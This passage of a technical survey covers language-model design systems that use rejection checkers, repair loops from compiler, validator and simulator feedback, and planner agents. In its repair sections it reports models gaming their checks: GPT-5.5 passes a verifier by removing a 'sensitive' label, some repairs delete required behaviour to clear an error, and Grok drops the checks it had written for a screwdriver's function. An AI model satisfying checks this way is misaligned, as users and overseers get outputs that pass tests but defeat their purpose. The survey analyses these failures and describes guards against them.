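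The machines became more alike during training. In a separate run without the supervised stage, Zhang and colleagues took 20 valid throwing machines at regular intervals and counted the changes needed to turn one machine's construction tree into another's. The average fell from 10.9 changes after 40 training steps to 2.4 after 400. The average was 15.7 for 20 catapults by human players and 9.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other measures of diversity fluctuated more, but most also ended lower than they began.

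Zhang and colleagues observed that training mostly adjusted supports, positions and orientations within one kind of mechanism and rarely produced a new kind. This limits the benefit of generating more candidates, because near-copies of one machine tend to succeed or fail together.

### Guarantees, costs and new rules

A checker can guarantee that no illegal brick enters a design, but only if the model finds a legal one before reaching the limit on rejections. Yuan and colleagues allowed 200 rejections per design. Most of their models completed all or nearly all designs within that limit, but a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained on the best-matching examples completed only 18.9%. Pun and colleagues didn't use rejection with the untrained Llama because that model caused too many rejections. Training alone doesn't guarantee valid designs, and about one in 100 of STABLE's designs still contained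 a collision.

The two approaches work well together. With rejection, Yuan and colleagues' reinforcement-trained Qwen model produced only valid designs, and 84.3% were stable at the first attempt, compared with 77.2% for the model trained on all the data, even though the reward didn't include stability. One round of rollback and regeneration raised the share to about 95%, close to the 98% expected from two independent attempts. For a model like STABLE, a collision test on the finished design would catch the remaining faults with almost no extra computation.

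Training does much of the computation up front instead of during each design. Zhang and colleagues' supervised stage took 72 hours on eight GPUs, and reinforcement learning took about another 48 hours. This is worthwhile only if the model then produces many designs. Training also needs fast checks because it scores thousands of designs. Yuan and colleagues wanted to compare rendered images, but each image took about a minute, so they compared occupied grid cells instead. A slow but accurate simulator is more practical in a rollback system, which may run it only a few times per design.

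The evidence on how checkers affect diversity is weaker than the evidence on how training does. Pun and colleagues compared each BrickGPT design with the most similar one in the training data and found clear differences, but they didn't measure how much designs for the same caption vary. Rejection and rollback leave the model unchanged, so they shouldn't cause the steady narrowing that Zhang and colleagues saw, though they can still favour some designs over others, as token masks do.

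Checkers should also adapt more easily to new rules. To ban 1×1 bricks, a developer could remove them from BrickGPT's library, and the program would then reject them, although the model would keep proposing them. STABLE would need a new reward and more training. None of these studies changed a rule after training, so this advantage is untested. The closest evidence comes from Besiege, where Zhang and colleagues tested each trained model on the other task. The model trained on throwing built a movement machine that scored 43.7, more than twice the original model's best, but only 28 of its 50 machines were valid, compared with 46 for the original.

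New parts are a harder test than new rules. A simple overlap check is enough for eight rectangular bricks, but LDraw's library has more than 24,000 parts, many of which connect in other ways. *BrickNet* (Kulits and Schmid, 2026) labels the connectors on each part with their type and exact position. The model specifies two connectors and any remaining freedom, such as the angle of rotation, and a compiler works out where the part goes. *BriConstrain* (2026) applies geometric constraints during generation to both this format and one that leaves the connections implicit. *BrickBench* (2026) uses a physics simulator to test stability. It rejects any assembly with collisions, then simulates the rest under gravity and counts an assembly as stable if no point moves more than three quarters of the height of a stud. Labelled connectors let a program check parts that the model has rarely seen, but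 the model still has to learn where those parts are useful.

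## Repair from compiler and validator messages

In a repair loop, a checker returns a report of what failed and where, and the model uses this diagnostic feedback to revise its output. The feedback might be a compiler error with a line number, the name of a field with the wrong type, or the names of two overlapping parts. By contrast, when BrickGPT's checker rejects a brick, the model writes another without any information about what was wrong with the first.

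### The loop and its settings

The basic algorithm is short:

```
artefact = model(task)
repeat at most R times:
    errors = check(artefact)
    if there are no errors: accept the artefact and stop
    artefact = model(task, artefact, errors)
accept the last artefact only if it passes the check
```

The developer of a repair loop has to choose what the message contains, how many earlier attempts the model sees, how many rounds to allow and when to stop. Published loops differ on all four, and in what they repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) covers Python functions, *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) covers C programs, and *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers control programs for industrial machines. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applies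 the loop to models of railway layouts, and *TraceCAD* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies it to CAD programs.

| Artefact | What the model receives about the failure | Limit | When a repair counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | last program, error message | 4 repairs | all tests pass |
| C programs | last program, compiler errors | 4 repairs | the program compiles |
| Control programs | last program, compiler errors | 1 repair per candidate | it compiles and keeps the required inputs and outputs |
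| Railway models | broken rule, its location, possible local changes | 2 rounds, 6 fields each | all rules and task requirements hold |
| CAD programs | failed step, errors, rendered views, earlier edits | 5 failures in a row | the program runs, exports files and passes a visual check |

Arimbur sent the model only the latest program and its error, while Kjellberg and colleagues kept a log of every attempt and error message for the current task. A log uses more tokens each round, but it shows the model which fixes have already failed. Fan and colleagues kept the latest four exchanges in full and shortened the older ones. They also separately recorded which requested features were finished, which step had failed and which edits the system had tried.

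Most of the benefit of repair comes in the first few rounds. In Arimbur's tests, the first two repairs brought 76% to 95% of the gain from four. For 14 of the 16 models that Kjellberg and colleagues tested, at least 92% of the programs that compiled within five attempts did so within three.

Repair normally stops when a checker finds no more errors, but a model can also learn when to stop. In *IterCAD* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model turns engineering drawings into CAD code. At each turn it compares the code with the drawings and outputs either REVISE, with new code, or STOP. The training data included 22,000 examples, many of which paired a correct program with a version containing a deliberate error, such as a missing hole. This approach can correct code that runs without errors but produces a shape that doesn't match the drawings, which no compiler would report. It doesn't guarantee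 a correct program, because the model may output STOP while errors remain.

### From error message to corrected model

One of the railway tasks shows a repair in full. Ma and colleagues fixed the tracks and the positions of the sensors, and GPT-5.6 Luna chose the remaining values, such as which sensors each route requires. In simplified form, it wrote:

```
route r1: entry m_in,       exit m_boundary, requires [n1, n3]
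route r2: entry m_boundary, exit m_out,      requires [n2, n3]
```

Here `m_in`, `m_boundary` and `m_out` are signals, and `n1` to `n3` are sensors. The file loaded without structural errors and passed five of the six railway rules. The remaining rule concerns neighbouring pieces of track. If one route requires the sensor on a piece of track and a different route requires the sensor on the next piece, the first route must end at the signal where the other begins. The checker returned this:

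```
SemaphoreNeighbor: FAIL
[m_out, r2, r1, n2, n3, t2, t3]
```

The list gives a signal, two routes, two sensors and two track segments. Segment `t2` leads to `t3`. Route `r2` requires the sensor on `t2` (`n2`), and route `r1` requires the sensor on `t3` (`n3`). So `r2` should end where `r1` begins, but `r2` ends at `m_out` and `r1` begins at `m_in`.

Luna changed one field so that `r1` requires `n1` and `n2`. Now only `r2` requires `n3`. The step from `t2` to `t3` can still switch routes, but only from `r1` to `r2`, and `r1` ends at `m_boundary`, where `r2` begins. The result passed all six rules. Both routes stayed active and each still required two sensors, as specified in the task.

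The message narrowed the search to two routes and two sensors, and Luna also received a list of possible local changes. If the message had been only "fail", any sensor choice on either route could have been the cause.

### Repair against resampling

A repair loop with five attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if the error messages are useless, because each attempt is another chance to succeed. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) introduced a fairer test, which compares repair with resampling, where the same number of tokens is spent on fresh attempts.

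Suppose a fresh attempt uses 500 tokens and a repair uses 1,000, because the model must also read the failed program and the error message. Two repairs then use as many tokens as four fresh attempts. If each fresh attempt succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of four succeeds 76% of the time. Each repair would have to succeed 51% of the time for two repairs to do as well.

Olausson and colleagues tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of programming problems. After accounting for the extra compute that repair uses, the gains were often modest and sometimes absent. Gains were substantially larger when a stronger model wrote the feedback. In a small study with human feedback, GPT-4 appeared far worse than people at debugging the code it had written. Olausson and colleagues concluded that repair was probably limited by the model's ability to explain what was wrong.

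*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) used a placebo to separate the benefit of the error message from the benefit of another attempt. After a failure, the model received either the original prompt again, its failed program with a notice that it was wrong, the failed program with the real test output, or the test output with an instruction to diagnose the fault in words first. The table shows the percentage of 378 short Python tasks that each of three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder solved within eight retries.

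| Model | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Notice only | Test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

With test output, the smallest model scored 12.2 points higher than on its first attempt but 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts. Real test output was never significantly better than the placebo notice. Verma matched the number of retries but not the number of tokens. Fresh attempts used the fewest output tokens, so an equal token budget would probably have favoured them more.

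Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. A model that saw its failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. The size of the loss depended on how good the first attempts were. With the placebo notice, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which solved 20% of tasks at the first attempt, scored 13.8 points lower than it did with resampling. For the 7B Qwen model, the gap was 1.9 points and not significant.

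This trend suggests that repair should work better with stronger models, and Arimbur's results are consistent with that. Arimbur tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Up to four repairs raised the share of solved problems by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on one benchmark and by 16.0 to 30.0 on another. Those gains are relative to a single attempt, so they don't show how much the messages contributed. In a separate comparison with resampling, however, repair became more advantageous as models became more capable.

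Part of the gain in Arimbur's study had little to do with programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on the first benchmark, but its initial score was low partly because its reasoning text sometimes prevented the software from extracting the code. In both studies, the same tests produced the error messages and determined the score, so a message could reveal an expected answer. Parsers, schema validators and collision tests avoid this problem because their rules are equally available when the system is in use.

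### A validator or the model's own critique

A language model can also look for its own mistakes without a checker. Ma and colleagues compared this with validator-guided repair, starting both from the same faulty railway models. They gave Luna 24 railway tasks three times each, for 72 runs. Each result had to pass structural checks, follow the six railway rules and meet the task's requirements.

Only 23 of the 72 initial models passed. The number rose to 29 when Luna reviewed its own work with the rules in the prompt, and to 51 when it used messages from the validator. Validator-guided repair also used fewer tokens, about 336,000 compared with about 465,000 for self-repair.

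The experiment didn't include resampling, but the token counts allow a rough comparison. The tokens spent on validator-guided repair were enough to generate about 65 new models, slightly more than one for each of the 49 failures. At the initial success rate of 32%, these would have brought the total number of successes to about 44. That estimate is probably too high, since failures tend to concentrate on particular tasks, so validator-guided repair probably worked better than resampling here.

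Besides the validator's messages, the validator-guided branch received possible local changes, and it rejected any edit that broke a rule the model had previously satisfied. Its advantage over self-repair disappeared with a stronger model. Of the same 24 tasks, Luna solved 6 at the first attempt, 8 after self-repair and 13 after validator-guided repair, while GPT-5.6 Terra solved 18 at the first attempt and 22 after either kind of repair.

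Repair rates are much higher when researchers insert the faults themselves. Ma and colleagues deliberately damaged railway models, and self-repair succeeded in 129 of 144 runs and validator-guided repair in 140. High success on inserted faults is weak evidence of how well a repair loop fixes a language model's own mistakes, because an inserted fault sits in an otherwise correct design, while the language model's own mistakes may be tied to several of its choices.

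### Programs that compile but still fail

Kjellberg and colleagues gave 16 models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, 699 C programming tasks and access to the gcc compiler. After up to five attempts, the share of programs that compiled was 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points higher than with a single attempt, depending on the model. The share rose from 92.0% to 99.9% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 18.0% to 97.4% for Qwen3-4B.

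The comparison has no resampling baseline, which matters for the largest gain, that of Qwen3-4B. Its second answers had almost no text in common with its first ones, so it was mostly writing new programs instead of repairing old ones. Sampling again without the error messages might have worked as well.

Compiling is a much weaker requirement than solving the task. Kjellberg and colleagues checked three tasks by hand for all 16 models. The number of incorrect programs fell from 26 of 48 to 14, but the number of fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the other programs that improved became partly correct, which for a C program often means it runs but lacks an essential component.

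Chen and colleagues measured the same gap on a larger scale. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 301 tasks for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machines. A controller works in short cycles called scans. In each scan it reads its inputs, runs the program and updates its outputs. A program passed the execution test only if its outputs matched those of a reference program after every scan.

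CycleGen generates five candidate programs and tries once to repair each one that fails to compile. The same model writes tests before it writes any code, and the system picks the candidate that does best on them. The table shows the effect of each part, averaged over the eight models.

| Set-up | Compiles | Passes execution | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 84.93% | 74.63% | 1,929 |
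| Five candidates, first that compiles | 92.23% | 79.94% | 9,740 |
| Five candidates and tests | 92.23% | 81.02% | 16,015 |
| Five candidates and compiler repair | 94.85% | 81.69% | 11,922 |
| Five candidates, tests and compiler repair | 94.89% | 83.31% | 18,197 |

Removing compiler repair from the full system lowered the share of programs that compiled from 94.89% to 92.23%, and the share that passed execution by about 2.3 points. The effect is small because at least one of the five candidates usually compiles without repair. But generating a few candidates and then repairing used tokens more efficiently than generating many candidates. Repair added 2.3 points with about 2,200 tokens per task, whereas going from three candidates to five added 0.9 points with about 4,800. Going from five to eight used another 7,100 tokens and brought no improvement.

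Even with everything enabled, 11.6% of all results compiled but failed execution. In one example, GPT-4o had to write a shift register, which stores four bits and moves each along one place when triggered. Its program overwrote the first bit before copying it to the second, so the new value spread to all four places at once. The program compiled, and a later reset made its final outputs correct. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of the 157 failures of this general kind that Chen and colleagues examined.

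Repairing code from compiler messages alone can improve compilation without improving function. Chen and colleagues adapted LLM4PLC, an older method that makes such repairs. The adapted version's code compiled 90.5% of the time, compared with 84.9% for a single attempt, but passed execution 74.4% of the time, compared with 74.6%. Their version left out LLM4PLC's formal verification, so this is evidence about compiler repair, not about LLM4PLC as a whole. Feedback from physical tests more directly addresses the gap between compiling and working, because it shows how an artefact behaves.

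### How repairs go wrong

An error message may describe a symptom without identifying its cause. If a model answers in Python or writes an explanation with no code, gcc reports syntax errors, and a model that takes them literally will look for a missing bracket. Kjellberg and colleagues classified the errors on the tasks where the compiler helped most. Calls to undefined functions and similar errors fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75%, but answers in the wrong programming language fell by only 44%, and failures to separate code from the surrounding text by 36%. A simple check for the last two faults before compilation could give the model a clearer message.

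Clear messages help less when the fault is in the logic. Arimbur found that models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs and gives the wrong answer. The message for an undefined name identifies the line to change, while the fault behind a wrong answer could be anywhere in the program.

Models also repeat themselves. When a C program by Gemma 3 27B still didn't compile after three attempts, the model changed an average of 0.1 lines in the fourth attempt and none in the fifth. To avoid wasting tokens on such retries, a repair loop can compare each new output with the last one and start over when they are nearly the same. It can also make the model's choices more random, as BrickGPT does when the model repeats a rejected brick.

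The most harmful repairs satisfy the checker by removing something the user wanted. Ma and colleagues give an example from car software. An event should trigger a function every 10 milliseconds, but it refers to a function that doesn't exist. Deleting the event removes the error but also the required behaviour. Their system therefore checks every repair against the original requirements as well as the general rules. Chen and colleagues reject a repaired program if it changes the inputs or outputs specified in the task.

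A verifier can't catch violations of requirements that the user hasn't stated. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (Cunha, 2026) describes a loop in which GPT-5.5 writes rules for how software components interact. A verifier then searches for a counterexample, a sequence of actions that breaks a safety condition, and returns it to the model. One application required that no failed message in a queue carry the label "sensitive". GPT-5.5 met this condition on its first attempt by removing the label from failed messages. The rule passed verification even though it defeated the purpose of the label.

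To address this, Cunha added examples of behaviour that the design must allow or forbid. With one example of each kind, GPT-5.5 produced the intended rules on the first attempt. Across 12 design variants, such examples led to the intended design more consistently than instructions in ordinary language did, although very small sets sometimes caused the model to overfit.

### Local edits in TraceCAD

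Fan and colleagues designed TraceCAD to limit both lost features and repeated edits. Its programs consist of named steps, such as `motor_body` or `output_flange`, so the system can link an error to a modelling operation. After a failure, it identifies the step most likely to have caused it and allows edits only to that step and the steps that supply its inputs. It tries up to three candidate edits and runs the whole program with each. If images from before and after the edit both exist, a vision model then compares them to look for unintended changes. The system also records rejected edits so that later attempts can avoid them.

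In one case, a model was building an electric motor with a gearbox. The step `gearbox_plugs` tried to fuse a plug on top of the gearbox with another on its side. The function has to return a single solid, but the plugs didn't touch, so the program stopped. TraceCAD rejected the first candidate edit because it lacked a valid step block. The second edit changed 19 lines and kept the plugs separate until the final assembly, where each touches the gearbox. The program then ran, and the code for the motor, flange, shaft and terminal box didn't have to change.

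Fan and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and tested each version on 200 designs. The recovery score is 1 if the first repair attempt produces valid CAD files, ½ if the second does, and so on, and 0 if none does. Geometric damage is the share of correct geometry that repair removed plus the amount of wrong geometry that it introduced.

| Version | Recovery score | Geometric damage | Calls to the coding agent | Tokens per design |
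|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.92 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 103,600 |
| Without the record of features and steps | 0.49 | 0.53 | 2.3 | 137,900 |
| Without local edits | 0.49 | 0.73 | 3.0 | 137,100 |

Local edits halved the damage and the number of calls. The recovery scores are less reliable, because each version was scored only on the designs whose first program failed, and those designs differed between versions. Fan and colleagues also ran each version only once.

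The full system produced valid files for all 200 designs, but the final shapes had an average overlap of only 0.36 out of 1 with their targets. Repair isn't responsible for the whole gap, because the model worked from a text description based on a single image, which can't specify every detail. Removing the visual check reduced token use to 78,200 per design and lowered the overlap to 0.32.

Preservation checks can also block a necessary repair. In the railway experiment, 20 models remained faulty after validator-guided repair. For 16 of them, the loop ended because the proposed change would have broken a rule that the model already satisfied. Some of these faults may need two changes at once because either change alone would cause a violation. TraceCAD can rewrite the whole program when a local edit isn't enough. If most of the first attempt is wrong, Verma's results suggest that the language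 model should start again without seeing it.

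## Repair from simulation feedback

A compiler or schema validator reports a fault in the artefact, such as an undefined name on a particular line. A simulator runs an artefact that has already passed such checks and measures how it behaves. A gripper whose parts are all valid can still drop its load, and the model has to infer the cause from measurements of motion, force and contact.

### A gripper that missed its second grasp

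In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), largely the same team that built BesiegeField, had models design mechanisms as CAD assemblies and revise them after physical simulation. One task in their new benchmark, FunCAD, is to design a gripper whose two parallel jaws move together, driven by a single input. The gripper must grip a block, hold it against a load of 5 newtons, release it and then repeat the sequence.

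Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 designed a gripper in which a central plunger pulls on two symmetric links to close the jaws. In Fable's own short test, the gripper closed, held the block and released it. The formal test lasted eight seconds and ran two cycles without putting the block back between them. The first grasp worked, but in the second the gripping force was 0 newtons, below the required minimum of 10.

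A jammed linkage and an empty grip both produce no force on the block, so that reading alone doesn't identify the fault. The motion before the second grasp showed that the block had tipped off its rest after the first release, so the jaws closed on nothing. Fable enlarged the contact pads from 12 × 12 mm to 20 × 20 mm, widened the rest and lowered the limit on the input force from 50 to 35 newtons. The block then stayed in place, the second grasp reached 14.40 newtons under the same 5-newton load, and all 16 checks passed.

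The failed check measured the grasp, but the repair had to change what happened during the release. The first design would have passed a test that used only one grasp or reset the block between cycles.

### How FunCAD tests a mechanism

FunCAD's benchmark covers 46 kinds of mechanism, from hinged toolboxes and clothespins to alarm clocks and coin sorters. Each task specifies the required behaviour but not the mechanism, which makes testing harder. For example, no single test script can operate both an alarm clock whose weight must be raised and one whose mainspring must be wound.

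The scaffold, meaning the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop, handles this in four steps:

1. A model called the constructor designs the CAD assembly, states its physical assumptions and writes operating instructions.
2. A second model call, the test-binding agent, connects the task's fixed test template to this particular design. For a windscreen wiper, the template refers to an input and a wiper angle, and the agent identifies the crank as the part to drive and the rocker as the part to measure. It may not change the design.
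3. A program runs the simulation, compares the measurements with the limits and decides whether each check passes.
4. The constructor receives the failed checks, the measured values and any errors, and revises the design. The program then runs every test again.

Rerunning everything matters because one repair can cause another fault. In a two-cylinder engine linkage designed by Grok 4.6, the crank kept reversing, so Grok enlarged the flywheel to smooth the motion. The larger wheel then hit a cylinder, and Grok had to move it outwards. To catch such collisions, the program checks the original CAD shapes for overlaps ten times per simulated second.

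One wiper failed its first formal test because the simulated motor kept reversing the crank. The constructor requested gentler speed control and an extra second of observation, and the same CAD model then passed, with four complete sweeps (minimum three) and a return error of 0.002 degrees (maximum one degree). Tasks allow such adjustments as long as the required functions stay the same, and the scaffold records each change. A pass therefore shows that a mechanism works under conditions that its constructor partly chose.

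The simulator also simplifies gears by passing rotation from one to the next without computing the contact between their teeth. Based on the average time per simulation step, computing that contact in a three-stage gearbox would take about 5,364 seconds for six seconds of motion, and the limit is 300 seconds per test. The simplified version took about 140 seconds to simulate 1.2 seconds of motion. It can't detect faults in how the teeth meet, so its feedback can't lead a language model to repair them. Zhang and colleagues 3D-printed and operated several of the mechanisms, including a two-digit counter and a gravity timer, but they didn't measure how often designs that succeed in simulation also work when printed.

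### Pass or fail against full diagnostics

To find out which part of the scaffold helps, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 different amounts of support. Each model had one attempt per task and up to three hours of active working time, and a separate agent set up the final tests of every design. The table shows how many of the 46 tasks each model solved.

| Support during design | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
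|---|---|---|
| Written requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator, with tests of the model's own choice | 8 | 10 |
| Full scaffold, but only pass or fail reported | 0 | 8 |
| Full scaffold with diagnostics | 22 | 19 |

With the full scaffold, Astra solved 15 tasks that it had not solved with only the simulator, and failed one that it had solved. Grok gained 11 tasks and lost two. Differences this one-sided are unlikely to be chance, but some of the gain may not come from better repairs. With the full scaffold, the constructor worked against the same test templates that the final evaluation used. Designs from the first two set-ups had to be adapted to those tests afterwards, and counted as unsolved if the adaptation failed.

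Astra's score of zero with pass/fail reports mostly reflects its decisions to stop early. In 43 of its 46 runs, it delivered unfinished work, typically with about 138 of its 180 minutes left, and it repeatedly explained that it lacked the evidence to choose a next revision. Many of those mechanisms never went through a complete evaluation. Grok worked until time ran out on 36 tasks and solved eight. Its fall from 19 to eight is a better estimate of what the diagnostics contribute.

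Neither model did better with professionally organised tests and hidden measurements than with its own tests and visible measurements. The pass/fail version hid the motion data from the models even when they ran their own simulations during development, which removed their main way of finding faults.

Grok's attempts at a spring-latch door lock illustrate the difference between diagnostic and pass/fail feedback. With diagnostics, a late version passed 13 of 15 checks, and the two it failed tested whether the latch caught again after the door closed. The latch was resting on the edge of the strike plate, the metal plate on the door frame, instead of entering its opening. Grok reshaped the slope of the latch and added a shoulder to catch the plate, and all 15 checks passed. The latch still overlapped the faceplate in the geometry check, so Grok trimmed the faceplate. In the pass/fail version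 of the task, Grok revised the hinges, handle bearings, cam, latch and strike plate without learning which had caused the failure, and it never solved the task.

A model can learn more from pass/fail results by designing its tests well. When Astra's toolbox failed to open, Astra tested it once with the turning force in each direction. Only the test with the reversed force passed, so Astra concluded that it had listed the two parts of the hinge in the wrong order. It swapped them, and the normal opening test passed. This method takes one test for each possible cause, so a mechanism with many parts can require too many tests to be practical.

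Images contributed much less than measurements. When Zhang and colleagues withheld all images from the constructor but kept the full diagnostics, Astra solved 20 tasks and Grok 18, close to their results with images. The sets of solved tasks differed more than the totals did, but with one attempt per task, much of that could be ordinary variation between runs.

### Checks that disappear during repair

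A model that writes its own tests can drop a requirement while trying to fix something else. One FunCAD task is to design a ratchet screwdriver that must turn the screw when the handle moves forward and leave it in place when the handle moves back. Working with only the simulator, Grok wrote a 1.40-second test with two strokes under load. The simulation produced numerically invalid results, so Grok replaced the test with a 0.20-second one that only advanced the simulation in small steps.

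The repair got the simulation running again without errors, but the screwdriver's bit barely moved in the new test. Grok never repeated the checks on the forward and return strokes, so the screwdriver's main function remained untested. Grok did describe the short run as a basic test and didn't claim that the screwdriver worked.

In a separate run with the full scaffold, the fixed template kept those checks in place. Grok's second design passed all four checks on the strokes but failed both checks on whether the bit slipped backwards. That run didn't solve the task either, but the failed checks showed which fault to repair.

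Testing parts separately can likewise miss problems in how they work together. Astra, also working with only the simulator, ran the ticking mechanism of an alarm clock for 600 simulated seconds and tested the striker on its own. It never tested setting, triggering and stopping the alarm while the clock kept time. In the finished clock, the hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever. Fixed templates prevent such omissions only for the functions they cover, so for a new request someone still has to write and review a complete list of functions to test.

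### A score or a record of the motion

In the Besiege experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared feedback with and without motion data. After each simulated throw, they gave the model that revised the machine one of three kinds of feedback. The first was the score alone. The second added the boulder's greatest distance and height, and its position every 0.2 seconds. The third, full feedback, also included the position, orientation or speed of particular blocks during a chosen interval, as requested by another model call.

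The table shows mean scores on the throwing task after five rounds of revision, counting only valid machines. The second column gives the number of valid machines under full feedback.

| Model | Valid machines | Full feedback | No follow-up queries | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 15.73 | 14.89 | 9.68 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 9.10 | 8.50 | 5.75 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 6 | 5.21 | 4.05 | 2.81 |
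| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 4.82 | 4.37 | 2.76 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 3 | 4.62 | 4.89 | 4.79 |
| o3 | 3 | 5.34 | 4.06 | 7.05 |

The first four models scored 58% to 85% higher with full feedback than when they were given only the score. Most of that gain came from the basic motion record, and the follow-up queries added about one point or less. Doubao did about equally well with all three kinds of feedback. o3 did better with only the score, but its three machines varied so much under full feedback (a standard deviation of 5.36 around a mean of 5.34) that a single machine could have reversed the result. All the samples are small, so the consistent gain across four models is more convincing than any one row.

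A search can use scores to choose which machines to keep, but a score doesn't show what to change. Zhang and colleagues had their random machine-building program make random legal edits and keep the machines with the best simulated scores. With the same simulation budget, its throwing machines averaged only 0.91.

Most of the improvement came early, as it did with compiler messages. Gemini's machines averaged 8.18 before any simulation feedback, 15.04 after two rounds and 16.44 after ten. The models may level off because they keep adjusting their first idea, and a small change such as moving a catapult's container by one block can't fix a basic layout that is wrong. In a small study, people with little experience of the game alternated between planning, quick trials and larger redesigns, whereas the language models tended to make local edits to their original mechanism.

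### Keeping a record of earlier attempts

A model without access to its earlier edits may repeat one that failed or undo one that worked. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the revising model with and without a short summary of past edits and their results.

| Model | Valid edits with history | Valid edits without | Retries with history | Retries without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 54% | 3.24 | 3.69 |
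| o3 | 98% | 89% | 1.94 | 2.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 98% | 1.54 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 85% | 85% | 2.74 | 2.93 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83% | 92% | 2.50 | 2.75 |

The history helped Claude most, but Claude's percentages match 16 valid edits out of 17 and seven out of 13, so the samples may have been tiny. With the history, Qwen made valid edits less often but needed slightly fewer retries. The effect on validity evidently depends on the model. The history reduced retries slightly for five of the six models.

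FunCAD provides stronger evidence that keeping records helps, over a longer period. Grok made up to eight attempts per task, and every attempt had the full scaffold and its own time budget. When later attempts could read the designs, tests and feedback of earlier ones, Grok solved 36 of the 46 tasks. When each attempt started from scratch, at least one attempt succeeded on 24 tasks. The original single attempt solved 19.

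Repair solved 12 more tasks than resampling, the second set-up, with the same maximum number of attempts. Eight fresh attempts all failed on 22 tasks, at least 12 of which were solvable with the records. In Verma's experiments on short Python tasks, resampling did better than repair because small models copied their failed programs. A mechanism that passes 13 of 15 checks contains much more worth keeping than a short function that returns the wrong answer, and Grok 4.6 is far stronger than Verma's small models. The repair experiment doesn't show whether the old designs, the tests or the measurements helped most.

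### Ten rounds on engineering tasks

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, tested repair on a wider range of engineering problems. Their benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks in nine fields, including control systems, structures, robotics and analog circuits. Simulators and other programs evaluate each design and return a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a detailed log. With a single attempt per trial, the best model, o3, passed 34.4% of the time.

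For the repair experiment, Guo and colleagues chose 71 tasks and four models: GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini. In each round, the prompt contained the task, the previous answers, their evaluation results and a request for an improved solution. All four models improved with more rounds, and o3 reached almost 60% after ten.

The experiment had no resampling baseline, but another result from Guo and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many tasks fresh attempts would solve. They ran every task in the full benchmark three times, and o3 passed all three trials on 61% of the tasks it passed at least once. Combined with the average pass rate, this implies that three fresh attempts would solve between 40% and 46% of the tasks. Ten would solve more, so feedback accounts for only part of the rise to 60%.

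Simulation feedback did not help models solve the five analog circuit tasks. All 12 model configurations scored 0% in single attempts, and the models in the repair experiment still failed after ten rounds. The highest average partial-credit score was 31 out of 100, and o3 averaged 20. A simulation log can show that an amplifier's gain is too low, but the model must know which component to change and what else the change will affect. Guo and colleagues classified the failures of three models across the benchmark and attributed 55% to 67% of the errors to missing domain knowledge and violated constraints, and at most 9% to arithmetic.

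These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may pass some of the circuit tasks. But more recent models still struggle with harder designs. Even with full diagnostics, Fable solved five of FunCAD's 15 most complex tasks in a single attempt, Astra solved one and Grok solved none.

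## Planner agents

In the repair loops above, one model usually revises its own design and tends to keep its first approach even when that approach can't work. A planner agent is a model call that splits the task into parts or steps before other calls build anything. Most studies add the planner together with reviewers, tools and extra attempts, so isolating the plan's effect takes some care.

### Who does what

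A typical system has a planner, a builder and one or more reviewers. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to design load-bearing parts. Each task is a JSON file that gives the available space, where the part is fixed and the forces on it. The planner receives the file and a picture of the set-up and writes a step-by-step modelling plan, which the builder turns into a Python program for a CAD library.

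One reviewer compares images of the shape with the plan and uses tools to check that the shape stays within the available space and connects the forces to the supports. The builder uses its comments to correct the code. Another reviewer runs a finite element analysis, which calculates the stresses in the part, and reports the safety factor (the strength of the material divided by the highest stress). If the safety factor is not between 2 and 5, the planner revises the plan.

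Plans vary in how much of the design they specify in advance. In the Besiege experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro's plan for a catapult described a wide, heavy base with a raised pivot, and a rotating block that swings a log with a container at its end. A more detailed planner instead wrote construction steps, such as attaching a log to the left of the starting block, another to the right, and then a small wooden block on top.

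The agent that builds a design may receive only what earlier agents pass on. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (Park and Chung, 2026) describes TopOptAgents, a system that writes programs to work out where a structure needs material. One agent turns the user's request into a JSON problem description, another checks it, and a planner writes a list of coding tasks. The agent that writes the code receives the description and the list, but not the request. A final agent compares the finished structure with the request and can send the work back to any earlier stage.

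### How a plan can help or hurt

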